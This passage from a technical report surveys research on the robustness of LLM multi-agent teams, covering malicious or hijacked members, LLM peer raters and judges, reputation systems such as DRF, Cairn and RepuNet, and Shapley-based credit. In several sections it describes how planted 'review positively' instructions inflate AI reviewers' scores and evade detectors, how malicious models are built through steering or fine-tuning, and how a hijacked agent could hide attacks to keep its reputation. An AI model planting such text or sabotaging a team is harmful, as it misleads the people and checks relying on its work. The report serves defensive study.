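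The cause also determines which old work the team should check again. A weak reader's mistakes may be anywhere in its record. If the reader was hijacked on Tuesday, the hijacking didn't affect its summaries from Monday. If an attacker built the reader, even its good summaries are suspect, because they may have been meant to raise its score.

### How much damage bad members do

In 2024, Huang and colleagues made one of the early comparisons of different team structures. They put one faulty agent at a time into six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's profile so that it kept its role but made errors that were hard to notice, or left the agent unchanged and inserted errors into its messages, by default in a fifth of the lines or sentences. The teams wrote code, solved trick maths questions, translated sentences and judged which of two texts was better,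 with each task scored from 0 to 100.

Chains did worst, losing 23.7 points on average. Teams of equals lost 10.5. Hierarchical teams, in which a higher-level agent oversees others that talk among themselves, lost 5.5. Huang and colleagues think hierarchies did better because the agent at the top sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one. But they tested only two systems of each type, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

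The harm also depended on the task and the faulty agent's role. Scores fell by 22.6 points in coding, 9.9 in maths, 5.4 in text evaluation and 4.7 in translation. Faulty agents that hand out work did more harm than faulty agents that carry it out. In MetaGPT, one of the six systems, the coding score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer.

Subtle errors did more damage than obvious ones. Teams coped better with broken syntax than with code that ran but did the wrong thing. In three systems, raising the share of bad lines in a message from 40% to 60% improved the results, because the other agents noticed and asked for corrections. Some teams did better with injected errors than without them. An obvious mistake could prompt agents to recheck the code and fix an older bug too, and in a debate a strange answer could get them out of a repetitive loop. The largest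 gain was 12.1%, for a debate team judging texts.

Sabotage was also more effective with stronger models. Rewriting an agent's profile lowered team scores by 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 and 18.2 with GPT-4o, because GPT-4o more reliably followed the instruction to make hidden errors. Two simple defences undid most of the harm in the cases tested. One told every agent to challenge what it receives, and the other added an inspector that corrects messages between agents. In a three-agent coding chain, a rewritten profile cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two defences together brought it back to 75.0.

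Later results from Xie and colleagues suggest that how well a team's structure protects it depends on the attack. When a malicious agent presented invented facts as common knowledge, coding accuracy fell by 29 points in a team of equals, 11 in a team with a central coordinator and 10 in a layered team. When the agent gradually changed the question instead, the layered team lost 25 points on school maths problems, while the team of equals lost only 7.

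The broadest comparison is Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*, a paper from the ACL conference on computational linguistics. They started with five honest models, each a version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B trained on a different subject, and added one malicious model that they had made in one of four ways:

- Prompting put harmful instructions in front of each question.
- Activation steering changed the model's internal activity while it ran, using h = h⁺ + α·v. Here h⁺ is the normal activity, v is a direction associated with malicious behaviour, and α sets the strength.
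- Fine-tuning trained the model on wrong, misleading or unsafe answers that GPT-4o had written.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for answers that a normal reward model scores as bad.

All four are malicious members in this report's terms, because an attacker controls them from the start. Prompting is the closest to hijacking, since the harm comes from text in the context. It was also among the least harmful, lowering scores by an average of 3.24% in teams that use a router and 3.65% in teams that exchange text. Reinforcement learning lowered scores by 12.29% in teams with a router.

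Yang and colleagues tested four designs on ten datasets covering safety, reasoning, knowledge, coding and instruction following. Routing, in which a router picks one model to answer each question, was the most fragile, because nothing checks the answer if the router picks the malicious model. The most damaging malicious model lowered average scores by 22% with one router and 35% with another. With the second router, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 0.738 to 0.260 under activation steering.

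Designs in which models exchange text held up better, with worst-case drops of about 5% for debate and 7% for written feedback. The other two designs merge the models' next-token predictions or their weights. Averaging the predictions caused no overall drop, because each model has only a small share in the result. One way of merging weights was equally safe because it kept a model only if adding it improved performance, but another lost up to 8%. Both designs usually need models with the same architecture or tokenizer, which rules out many real teams.

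Individual results varied a lot around the averages. In debate, the team's score fell in 21 of the 40 combinations of malicious model and dataset, rose in 18 and stayed the same in one. Yang and colleagues compared five honest models with the same five plus a malicious one, so some of these changes may come from having a sixth participant. In a smaller study of GPT-4o mini, Osimi and Khoriaty also found that discussion limits the damage. Their teams lost at most six percentage points on multiple-choice questions as long as honest agents outnumbered saboteurs. But with five malicious models in the pool, Yang and colleagues saw scores fall by 88.0% on a safety test and 58.9% on school maths.

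For routing and text exchange, Yang and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by having a judge or the models themselves identify suspicious members and leave them out. This recovered 95.31% of the original performance on average, though only 89.2% on the safety test. An outside judge did somewhat better than the models on their own. It scored each model's first answer and disabled the models with the lowest scores, which can help a team even when none of its members is malicious. On the safety test, debate scored 0.298 with the five honest models alone and 0.365 after the judge had screened a pool that included a malicious model. The method suited this experiment because the malicious models had been built to answer badly. Such a judge would be unlikely to remove a tester that leaked the customer list but wrote perfect reports, because the reports would score well.

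## Peer ratings and the reputation scores built from them

In peer evaluation, team members rate each other's work. When the reader agent hands over its summary of PDF packages, the planner, the coder and the tester can each rate it, and the team combines the ratings into a score for that task. Some teams use an LLM judge instead. A peer rating work does the same job as a judge, so results on LLM judges mostly apply to peers too.

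Peer evaluation assumes that raters can tell good work from bad, that most of them rate honestly, and that their mistakes are independent. When all three assumptions hold, several mediocre raters together can be as accurate as one good rater. If each of five raters recognises a bad summary 70% of the time, a majority of them recognises it 84% of the time, and with nine raters the figure is 90%. When raters are wrong more often than right, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of nine 27%.

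### Raters that are too generous

LLM raters can tell good work from bad to some extent, at least when they can read all of it. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models review 100 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and compared the models' ratings with the human reviewers'. The correlation was 0.64 for GPT-5, 0.50 for DeepSeek-Chat and 0.48 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

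Two of these models, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini, also gave higher ratings than the human reviewers, averaging about 7 out of 10 compared with 5.1. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in most of the 12 models tested on 898 papers, especially with weaker papers. Llama-3.3-70B exceeded the human ratings by 1.5 to 2.4 points, depending on the conference, but GPT-5.4 rated ICLR papers about half a point lower than the humans did. In Keuper's *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), many models favoured accepting more than 95% of papers.

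If raters added two points to every score, a team could correct for it by raising its pass mark. It is harder to correct for raters who inflate the scores of weak work more than those of good work, because this narrows the gap between good and bad members that a reputation score is supposed to measure.

### Raters that make the same mistakes

A rater may give an undeserved good mark because it would have made the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models judged other models' answers, and a judge tended to accept a wrong answer if it would have given that answer itself. Each judge therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, particularly models from the same provider. If the whole software team runs on one model, making it a clone group, an error typical of that model can get past every rater.

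Mixing models from different companies helps less than expected. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine LLM judges was worth about two independent ones. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single judge, and adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

A standard formula shows how this can happen. If the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ, then n raters are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nine raters are equivalent to two independent ones when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, adding more raters can never raise the equivalent number above 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

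The problem may extend beyond the usual kind of LLM. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges and another type of judge, called decision models, tended to be wrong on the same cases. Using each vendor's more expensive models did not remove the overlap.

MiniRep, the reputation system by Zhang and colleagues, partly addresses this. When it estimates how much support an answer has, it doesn't count members of one clone group as independent sources, and it caps the group's total influence. It also has a small separate model check each answer, so a member's reputation doesn't depend on agreement alone. On competition maths problems, MiniRep averaged 62% under attack, compared with 54% for the best rival method. But the cap requires a reliable list of which model each member runs on, and it doesn't address errors that models from different companies share.

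### Raters that read planted text

Text planted in a hijacked member's work can also influence its ratings. Much of the recent evidence on how well this works comes from scientific peer review, where some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers.

Li and colleagues hid one instruction to review positively at the start of each paper. Among the papers that each model had rated below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, Gemini-3-Flash raised its rating for 76%, and 71% reached 8 or more. GPT-5.4 raised its rating for 9.5%, and 1.8% reached 8. Some of those small rises may be ordinary variation. Newer models were not always safer. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, from May 2026, raised its rating for 74 to 79% of papers, depending on the conference.

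Zhou and colleagues found that the most effective of four fixed instructions raised DeepSeek-Chat's average rating from 7.06 to 9.86, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 7.03 to 8.94 and GPT-5's from 5.73 to 6.97. An attacker that could revise its text up to three times using the model's reviews raised DeepSeek-Chat's average to 10.00 and Gemini's to 9.84, but GPT-5's only to 6.99.

These success rates are much higher than the few percent at which planted text gets current frontier agents to take a harmful action, though the comparison is rough because the tests differ in many ways. One possible explanation is that models are less likely to recognize a generous mark as harmful than the sending away of a customer list. The latest models may also resist planted text better than the reviewers tested here, but low hijacking rates don't establish that for inflated marks, because those rates cover only harmful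 actions.

Several defences reduce the problem:

- **Looking for the injection first.** When Zhou and colleagues told DeepSeek-Chat to look for planted instructions before scoring, it found 99 of 100, and its average rating fell from 10.00 to 7.27. Individual ratings were still unreliable, with 25 papers more than 1.5 points too high and 17 more than 1.5 points too low. A separate detector that removed the text before review found 97 and left only three papers too high and none too low. But attackers who wrote their text to avoid detection got past the combined version in 76 of 100 papers.
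- **Filtering.** Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, attacked five judges on four tasks, one of which was code review. Their most effective attack succeeded 74% of the time against a small open model and 46% against GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In their tests, attacks got past individual defences such as filters 32 to 67% of the time. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) explains one limit of filters: they recognise commands by their wording, so they miss attacks that work through misleading content.
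- **Using several different judges.** Committees of seven different models cut the success rate to 10 to 19% in Maloyan and Namiot's study, the best result of any defence they tried.
- **Comparing instead of marking.** Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review of 45 studies, describe evidence that judges are easier to manipulate when they give each piece of work an absolute mark than when they choose the better of two pieces.

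A committee of raters helps only to the extent that different texts fool different members. If a planted text has a 10% chance of fooling each of five raters independently, it fools a majority less than 1% of the time. If all five run on one model and always react alike, it fools all of them 10% of the time. Real committees are somewhere in between. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, an attack that worked on one model also worked on another 50 to 63% of the time.

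The raters' instructions need protection too. Al Masoud and colleagues report that attacks on a judge's instructions succeeded 15 percentage points more often, on average, than attacks inside the work it was judging. They also describe a study in which small changes to the scoring criteria made a judge up to 27.9% less accurate about harmlessness, while its results on a standard test still looked normal. If a hijacked member of the software team can edit a shared file of scoring criteria, it could make every rating less reliable without influencing any rater directly.

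### Raters that are dishonest

Honest ratings can outweigh dishonest ones if few enough raters are dishonest. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, tested this in simulations with Cairn, a service where agents rate the tools, websites and other agents they use. Some simulated agents always gave wrong answers and rated every peer 0. These agents caused almost no false accusations while they were a clear minority, but as their share approached half, the system began to flag nearly all honest agents. The change was sudden, so a team that seems to handle one or two dishonest raters well may be close to failing.

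The honest raters in the simulation also knew whether each answer was right, and rated it 1 or 0 accordingly. Real raters are less certain, so the failure could occur with fewer slanderers. In the five-member software team, each member has four possible raters, so two hijacked members would make up half of an honest member's possible raters.

Weighting raters by reputation is meant to reduce dishonest raters' influence over time. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes such a system for shared knowledge bases. It calls its own argument that honest agents end up with higher scores "circular", since the argument assumes that honest agents already hold most of the weighted votes. Weighting therefore can't create an honest majority, though it can strengthen an existing one.

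A member can also rely more on its own experience. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent keeps its own table of reputations and combines direct evidence with others' reports, so that the reports can adjust its view but not overwhelm it. This protects against slander if the member has evidence of its own. The coder can learn from experience whether the reader's packages install properly, but not whether they are safe.

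### How DRF combines ratings

In DRF, the system by Lou and colleagues, a member's reputation affects both whether it gets work and how much its ratings of others count.

In each round, members write solutions and pass them to their peers, who read and rate them in the next round. After k rounds, these exchanges form what Lou and colleagues call a k-layer rating network, in which each node is one member at one time step. Solutions flow forward through the network, and the system then works backward to collect the ratings each member received. Members never rate their own solutions. DRF removes nobody while the network is forming, so every solution gets a rating.

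If wⱼᵢ is the mark that member j gives member i, equation 6 combines the marks into i's task score:

wᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ φⱼ, where φⱼ = exp(rⱼ) / Σₖ exp(rₖ)

Here rⱼ is the rater's reputation from the previous round. The exponential gives trusted raters more weight, and the division turns the weights into shares. As printed, the sum in the denominator includes every participant, even the one being rated, who gives no mark. With three equally trusted members, two marks of 0.85 would then give a score of only 0.57. The examples below include only the raters in that sum, so that the shares add up to 1.

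Because reputations lie between 0 and 1, this weighting counts a fully trusted rater (weight e¹) only about 2.7 times as much as a fully distrusted one (weight e⁰ = 1). Suppose three honest raters have reputations of 0.9 and two hijacked ones have reputations of 0.1. The honest raters have a combined weight of 3 × 2.46 = 7.38 and the hijacked pair has 2 × 1.11 = 2.21, or 23% of the total. If weights were proportional to reputation, the pair would have 7%.

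The difference in weights can decide whether bad work passes. Suppose the honest raters give a faulty program 0.5, the hijacked pair gives it 1.0, and the pass mark is 0.6. The program passes with equal weights (0.70) and with DRF's weights (0.62), but fails with proportional weights (0.53).

Flat weights also limit the damage when attackers hijack trusted raters. If three hijacked raters have reputations of 0.9 and seven honest ones have 0.3, proportional weights would give the hijacked three 56% of the total, while DRF gives them 44%. Neither rule helps much when an attack begins if all the raters have good records. If five raters all have reputations of 0.9 and two are newly hijacked, those two have 40% of the weight, the same as they would without a reputation system.

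### How reputation rises and falls

Every member starts with a reputation of 0.5. After each round, DRF compares the member's task score wᵢ with a pass mark that depends on the task. Lou and colleagues don't give its value, though their instructions to evaluators use 60 out of 100 as the boundary between usable and faulty work. If the member passes, equation 7 raises its reputation:

rᵢ(new) = rᵢ + α wᵢ (1 − rᵢ)

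If it fails, equation 8 lowers it:

rᵢ(new) = rᵢ − β wᵢ rᵢ

The coefficients α and β both default to 0.1. The formulas only make sense if task scores are on a scale from 0 to 1. With a raw mark of 90, a single good round would raise a reputation from 0.5 to 5.

Each round, Equation 7 raises a member's reputation by a fraction of its remaining distance to 1. With a task score of 0.9, that fraction is 9%, so the reputation after n rounds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.91ⁿ, which passes 0.9 after 18 rounds. Adequate work earns a high reputation almost as quickly as excellent work, since a member that always scores 0.7 passes 0.9 after 23 rounds and one with perfect scores does so after 16.

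Equation 8 has a more serious problem. As printed, it makes the loss of reputation proportional to the task score, so a member loses less for worse work. The loss should instead grow as the score falls, as the accompanying text describes, and replacing wᵢ with 1 − wᵢ would fix this. The table shows how many rounds of bad work it takes for a member's reputation to fall from 0.9 to below 0.5 under each version.

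| Task score each round | Equation 8 as printed | With 1 − wᵢ in place of wᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 rounds | 12 rounds |
| 0.2 | 30 rounds | 8 rounds |
| 0 | Never | 6 rounds |

The printed formula is probably a slip. The text there refers to an "Equation (12)", though the paper has only nine equations. Lou and colleagues' results don't show which version they ran, because both lower the reputation of a member with poor but nonzero scores. If a member scored 0.3 every round, its reputation would fall from 0.5 to 0.20 after 30 rounds under the printed formula and to 0.06 under the corrected one. The corrected version is the better one to use when building on DRF, because under the printed one a hijacked member could avoid losing reputation by doing work so bad that everyone gave it zero.

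Even the corrected formula is slow for this purpose. A reader with a reputation of 0.9 that started producing worthless summaries would stay above the planner's threshold of 0.5 for five tasks, and the outsider might need only one task.

A DRF reputation also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, so a new member at 0.5 looks the same as one that earned 0.5 over a hundred rounds with mixed results. Cairn, the rating service by Chard and colleagues, keeps a separate measure of confidence, which grows with the number of recent ratings, and pulls uncertain scores towards 0.5. One rating of 0 lowers a new agent's score only to 0.458, with a confidence of 0.25. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, so good ratings from long ago do little to raise an agent's score.

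### Choosing members

To choose members for the next round, DRF adapts a method called upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard approach to choosing among options of unknown quality. Always picking the best option so far could mean overlooking a better one after an unlucky start. UCB therefore gives each option a bonus that shrinks the more often it has been tried. DRF's equation 9 is:

Sᵢ = δ rᵢ + (1 − δ) cᵢ + √(γ ln N / nᵢ)

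In this formula, cᵢ is member i's cost, N is the total number of selections so far, and nᵢ is how often the team has selected member i. The weight δ balances reputation against cost, and γ is 2. Members with the highest S get the work.

DRF's stated aim is to prefer cheap members, but its formula adds the cost to S when it should subtract it. With δ at 0.7 and equal bonuses, a member with a reputation of 0.9 and a cost of 0.2 would get 0.69, while one with a reputation of 0.8 and a cost of 0.9 would get 0.83. Subtracting the cost gives 0.57 and 0.29, which puts the cheaper member with the better reputation first. DRF's reported costs were lower than its rivals', so the program itself probably subtracted the cost.

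The bonus can outweigh reputation. After 30 rounds with three members each, N is 90. A member that has worked in all 30 rounds gets a bonus of 0.55, and one that has worked in five gets 1.34. At equal cost, DRF would then choose the rarely used member with a reputation of 0.1 over the regular one with 0.85, because their totals before cost are 1.41 and 1.14. A distrusted member will therefore keep getting occasional work.

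Giving work to a suspected liar can hurt the team, but it also produces the ratings that reputation depends on. Chard and colleagues measured how well Cairn identified lying agents under different ways of choosing partners, using the F1 score, which is 1 when a system finds every liar and flags no honest agents. Cairn scored 1.00 when partners were chosen at random and 0.94 when they were chosen in proportion to reputation. It scored only 0.07 when a strict filter sent work only to agents with a good reputation, because the excluded agents got no more ratings that could confirm the suspicion. The filter may still have protected users by keeping work away from liars, even though Cairn could no longer identify them.

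In DRF, agents with a reputation above 0.9 "are exempted from further reputation checks", but the paper does not make clear what this exemption covers. If their reputation no longer changes, a reader that scored 0.9 for 18 rounds would reach 0.908 and stay trusted permanently, even if an outsider hijacked it in round 19.

The printed algorithm suggests a milder rule. It puts members with a reputation of 0.9 or higher straight into the team without calculating S, but after the round it updates the reputation of everyone who took part. Under this rule, one round with a score of 0.2 would lower the reader's reputation from 0.908 to 0.890, or to 0.836 with the corrected equation 8. The reader would lose its automatic place and have to compete with the others again, but it would still have one of the highest reputations in the team.

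### What the DRF experiments tested

Lou and colleagues used pools of 6, 12 and 18 agents. They set some agents to low ability, some to high and the rest to medium, and gave every agent the same starting reputation. DRF chose three agents for each coding task and five for each logic puzzle. The coding tasks came from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, and the puzzles from BigBench, a large collection of reasoning tests.

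The experiments compared DRF with several other systems that used the same kind of pool. DyLAN, which inspired DRF's rating network, also has agents rate each other and drops weak ones during a task. In Reflexion, agents evaluate an attempt and use the feedback to improve it. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | Agents in pool | DRF | DyLAN | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
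| Coding | 6 | 84.3 | 80.2 | 74.2 |
| Coding | 12 | 86.5 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Coding | 18 | 92.9 | 88.3 | 86.5 |
| Logic puzzles | 6 | 64.6 | 62.5 | 53.1 |
| Logic puzzles | 12 | 65.9 | 64.4 | 58.2 |
| Logic puzzles | 18 | 70.5 | 66.2 | 60.3 |

DRF did best in every row, beating DyLAN by 1.5 to 4.6 points. Its average cost on coding was also lower, 0.71 to 0.76 against DyLAN's 0.81 to 0.86, though these costs were random numbers assigned to the agents, not real prices. Lou and colleagues think DRF won because it remembers weak agents from one task to the next, while DyLAN can't exclude them from later rounds. That is plausible, but they did not test DRF with its reputation scores switched off. They also report only averages, without any measure of variation, so some of the smaller leads could be chance.

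The larger limitation is that the malicious agents had instructions to answer badly, and no agent changed from good to bad partway through.

The conditions also suited all three premises of peer evaluation. Mostly wrong answers to short coding problems are fairly easy to recognise. The evaluator prompt asked for strict marking and had no ability setting, so even an agent that was supposed to be malicious was told to rate its peers honestly.

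The experiment also did not reveal the problem of shared mistakes, even though every agent ran on DeepSeek-R1, which made the whole pool one clone group. The low-ability agents mostly failed because their prompt told them to, and the evaluators had no such instruction. In a real clone group, the worker and its raters would tend to be wrong about the same things and might fall for the same planted text. DeepSeek-Chat, from the same company, had the largest rating increase among the commercial reviewers in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, though DeepSeek-R1 may react differently.

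To test DRF fairly as a defence against prompt injection, researchers would have to hijack a member with a good reputation partway through the test, let it pass the planted text to its raters, and measure how much harm it did before the team stopped using it.

### Reputation as an incentive

A reputation system can also influence how participants choose to behave. Sellers in an online marketplace know that bad reviews drive customers away, so many deliver good products even when they could get away with worse ones. This incentive works even if the system never catches anyone, as long as participants care about their future scores.

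*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with RepuNet, a reputation system for societies of LLM agents. (MAS stands for multi-agent system.) After two agents meet, each writes a short description of the other's behaviour and gives it a score from −1 to 1. Each also updates its view of its own reputation. The agents can gossip about third parties, and they decide whether to stay in contact with another agent. They make all these judgements in response to prompts, without formulas like DRF's.

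Ren and colleagues ran it with 20 agents on GPT-4o mini, some inclined to help the group and others to help themselves. One of the three scenarios was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns more in a single meeting, but reputation can make cooperating the better choice over several. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation earn each agent 30 points. An agent that defects in every round gets 5 points in the first and, if its partners then defect in return, 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14.

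The other scenarios were a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game in which one agent could break its promise to share the profits. The table shows the proportion of cooperative behaviour over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| System | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
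| Without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation had a much larger effect than gossip alone. The agents' gossip was also more positive than people's. About 90% of it was positive in the energy scenario, which is not ideal for spreading warnings about a hijacked member.

Ren and colleagues' agents had their own goals, which a good reputation could help them reach, and none of them read injected text. The members of the software team already share a goal, so they don't have the problem that RepuNet addresses. An incentive to earn a better score can't improve a weak member's work, and a misled member treats its work as good.

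Whether an incentive can change a hijacked member's behavior depends on what the outsider wants. If the outsider plants text to make the reader recommend a package today, the reader's reputation next week doesn't matter to them, and they can plant another text for the reader's replacement. If the outsider wants to use the reader for longer, a good reputation helps the reader keep its access. The incentive would then encourage the hijacked reader to do good work between attacks and to hide the attacks better.

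A reminder in the model's context that bad recommendations lead to a bad score could still conceivably make the model less likely to obey the planted text. RepuNet's results do not settle this, because its agents had no outsider's instructions to resist.

RepuNet also isolates agents without needing their cooperation. Agents that exploited others lost their connections and ended up outside the main group. The same could happen to a hijacked member if its partners could see what it did. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can always see this, because their points show whether the other side defected, but the coder gets no such signal when it installs the outsider's package.

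Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, give raters incentives to be honest. Agents put up a stake, and if the system catches them giving dishonest ratings, they lose part of it, along with reputation and access to future work. Honest raters get more tasks. Hu and colleagues tested the wider system on six types of attack, including direct and indirect prompt injection, and its F1 scores for detecting attacks were on average about 15 to 17% higher than those of two existing methods. The only other experiment measured speed, and neither tested whether the penalties made raters more honest.

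Losing its stake would not deter a hijacked rater any more than losing its reputation would, but it might matter to the company that runs the rater. In an open market where agents from many companies work together, the prospect of losing money could persuade owners to protect their agents better against injection. The shop's owner runs all five members of the software team, so a fine on the reader would only move the owner's own money around.

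## Dividing credit for a joint answer

Peer raters judge each member's work separately, but often a team can check only the combined result. The shop's owner can see that the PDF invoices are wrong without knowing whether the reader chose a bad package, the coder misused a good one or the tester missed the fault. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, treat it as normal for teams of LLM agents that the evaluation covers the whole system and someone has to work out from it how much credit or blame each member gets.

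The simplest solution is to credit every member with the team's result. In one run in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), the members had to find contradictions, and a shared reward gave a member that had made only wrong claims as much as the members that found the contradictions. If the same five members always work together, equal credit also gives them identical scores, so the scores cannot distinguish between them.

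### The Shapley value

In 1951, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide credit for a joint result. A member's Shapley value is the change in the result when that member joins, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble.

Suppose the planner asks the coder, the tester and the reader to vote on whether a package is safe to install. The package is unsafe. The coder and the tester vote no, but the reader, which an outsider has hijacked, votes yes. A correct majority answer is worth 1, a wrong one −1, and a tie or an empty team 0. The table shows how much each member changes the team's value when it joins.

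| Order of joining | Coder | Tester | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, tester, reader | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tester, coder, reader | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Coder, reader, tester | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Tester, reader, coder | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Reader, coder, tester | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Reader, tester, coder | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Average** | **5/6** | **5/6** | **−2/3** |

In the third row, for example, the coder alone gets the answer right (1), the reader turns that into a tie (0), and the tester breaks the tie (1). The general formula is:

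φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the team size, S runs over every group without member i, and v(S) is the value of that group's answer. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the team in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The three values add up to 1, the value of the full team's answer. Shapley's rule always divides the team's full value among its members. It is the only rule that does this while also giving equal credit to members with equal effects, no credit to a member that never changes the result, and credit for combined tasks that equals the sum of a member's credits for each task.

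Leave-one-out, a method that needs less computation, only measures what happens when one member leaves the full team. It would miss the hijacked reader, because the coder and the tester still get the answer right without it. The reader's credit is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, as if it had done no harm. If all three members were honest, leave-one-out would also give each of them 0, because the other two could get the answer right without it, while the Shapley value would give each 1/3. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) prefers Shapley values for the related reason that members can mask each other's contributions.

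The drawback is that the number of groups to evaluate doubles with each new member. A team of three has 8 groups (counting the empty one), a team of five has 32 and a team of ten has 1,024. If members only vote, the votes already cast can be recounted for each group. But if members read each other's work, each smaller group has to do the job again, because the coder would have written a different program without the reader's summary. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) points out that reruns are also unstable, since a model may respond differently each time.

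The alternative method uses the record of a single run. An LLM traces each scored part of the final output back through the messages it was built from, and a formula divides the credit for that part among the members whose steps it depended on. If one member supplies the key evidence, another rephrases it and a third writes the answer from the original evidence, the first and third each get half the credit and the second gets none. In a team of three answering medical questions, the method made 85.7% fewer model calls than the full Shapley calculation, and the two rankings of members largely agreed (a rank correlation of 0.814, where 1 is perfect agreement).

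Jiang and colleagues also found that a member with a small contribution can still do a lot of damage when it fails, so a low contribution score doesn't justify leaving a member unmonitored.

### How credibility scores work

In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh use Shapley values to build a reputation system. Each agent has a credibility score (CrS) that starts at a default such as 0.5. The agents answer each question, the system combines their answers weighted by score, a judge rates the combined answer, and the system updates the scores.

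There are two ways to combine the answers. In one, a coordinator model reads all the answers along with the agents' scores and writes the final answer. The other converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes a weighted average:

x⁺ = (1/N) Σᵢ CrSᵢ v(Oᵢ)

Here N is the number of agents and v(Oᵢ) is the vector for agent i's answer. The system returns the answer whose vector is closest in direction to x⁺. This works like a weighted vote when, for example, two honest agents give one answer and three saboteurs (compromised members that answer wrongly) give another with an unrelated vector. The system then returns the honest pair's answer if their combined score is higher than the saboteurs'.

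The judge gives the combined answer a reward r between −1 and 1, comparing it with a reference solution if there is one. Each agent gets a contribution score, CSc, for its part in producing that answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues use Shapley values to calculate this score when the agents don't talk to each other and a formula combines their answers. Otherwise, an LLM judge reads the whole conversation and estimates each agent's share, including its influence on other agents.

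Contribution is meant to measure how much an agent affected the answer, whether for better or worse. In their conference slides, the researchers explain that an agent which keeps pushing the group towards wrong answers should have a high contribution and a low credibility. The update rule combines the two measures:

CrSᵢ(new) = CrSᵢ × (1 + η × CScᵢ × r)

The learning rate η is 0.1. An agent with a score of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.4 would rise to 0.52 after a right answer and fall to 0.48 after a wrong one.

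### When two negatives reward the saboteurs

The rule fails if the contributions are Shapley values and the saboteurs win. If an outsider has hijacked both the reader and the tester, those two outvote the honest coder on the unsafe package, and every value in the earlier example changes sign. The coder's Shapley value is 2/3, each saboteur's is −5/6, and the reward is −1.

The printed rule multiplies each saboteur's negative contribution by the negative reward, which gives a positive number. A saboteur's score therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × (1 + 0.1 × 5/6) = 0.542. The score of the coder, the only member that was right, falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × (1 − 0.1 × 2/3) = 0.467. Scores are supposed to stay between 0 and 1, but if this happened on every question and the votes stayed equal, each saboteur's score would pass 1 in nine rounds. The coder's would fall to 0.27 over the same nine rounds.

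The published paper requires the contributions to add up to 1, which could prevent this. The May 2025 preprint lacks that condition. In this example the contributions add up to −1. Dividing each one by that total changes each saboteur's contribution to 5/6 and the coder's to −2/3, and multiplying by the reward then gives everyone the correct sign. Yang and colleagues define their credit shares this way, though they use them only for successful runs. Ebrahimi and colleagues don't explain how they make Shapley values meet the condition.

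The problem doesn't arise with an LLM judge. Under the instructions in the appendix, the judge must return numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so no contribution is negative.

The appendix also contains evidence of an adjustment missing from the printed rule. Two worked examples list five agents' scores before and after a wrong answer. Under the printed rule, the total of the five scores would fall from 2.233 to 2.188 in one example and from 2.219 to 2.174 in the other. The recorded totals barely move, ending at 2.233 and 2.218. The program therefore seems to rescale the scores after each question, or to compare each agent's contribution with the average. A rule of the second type reproduces all ten recorded scores to within 0.0003:

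CrSᵢ(new) = CrSᵢ × (1 + 0.1 × (CScᵢ − 1/5) × r)

The paper refers readers to its supplementary material for the source code, and the project's page, University of Illinois Chicago's *Trustworthy LLMs and LLM Agents*, doesn't link to any code. The table applies the different versions to the vote the saboteurs won, with scores starting at 0.5. It assumes an LLM judge would blame the saboteurs equally and the coder not at all. The average contribution in a team of three is 1/3.

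| Contribution | Update rule | Honest coder | Each saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | As printed | 0.467 | 0.542 |
| Shapley value divided by the total | As printed | 0.533 | 0.458 |
| Judge's share | As printed | 0.500 | 0.475 |
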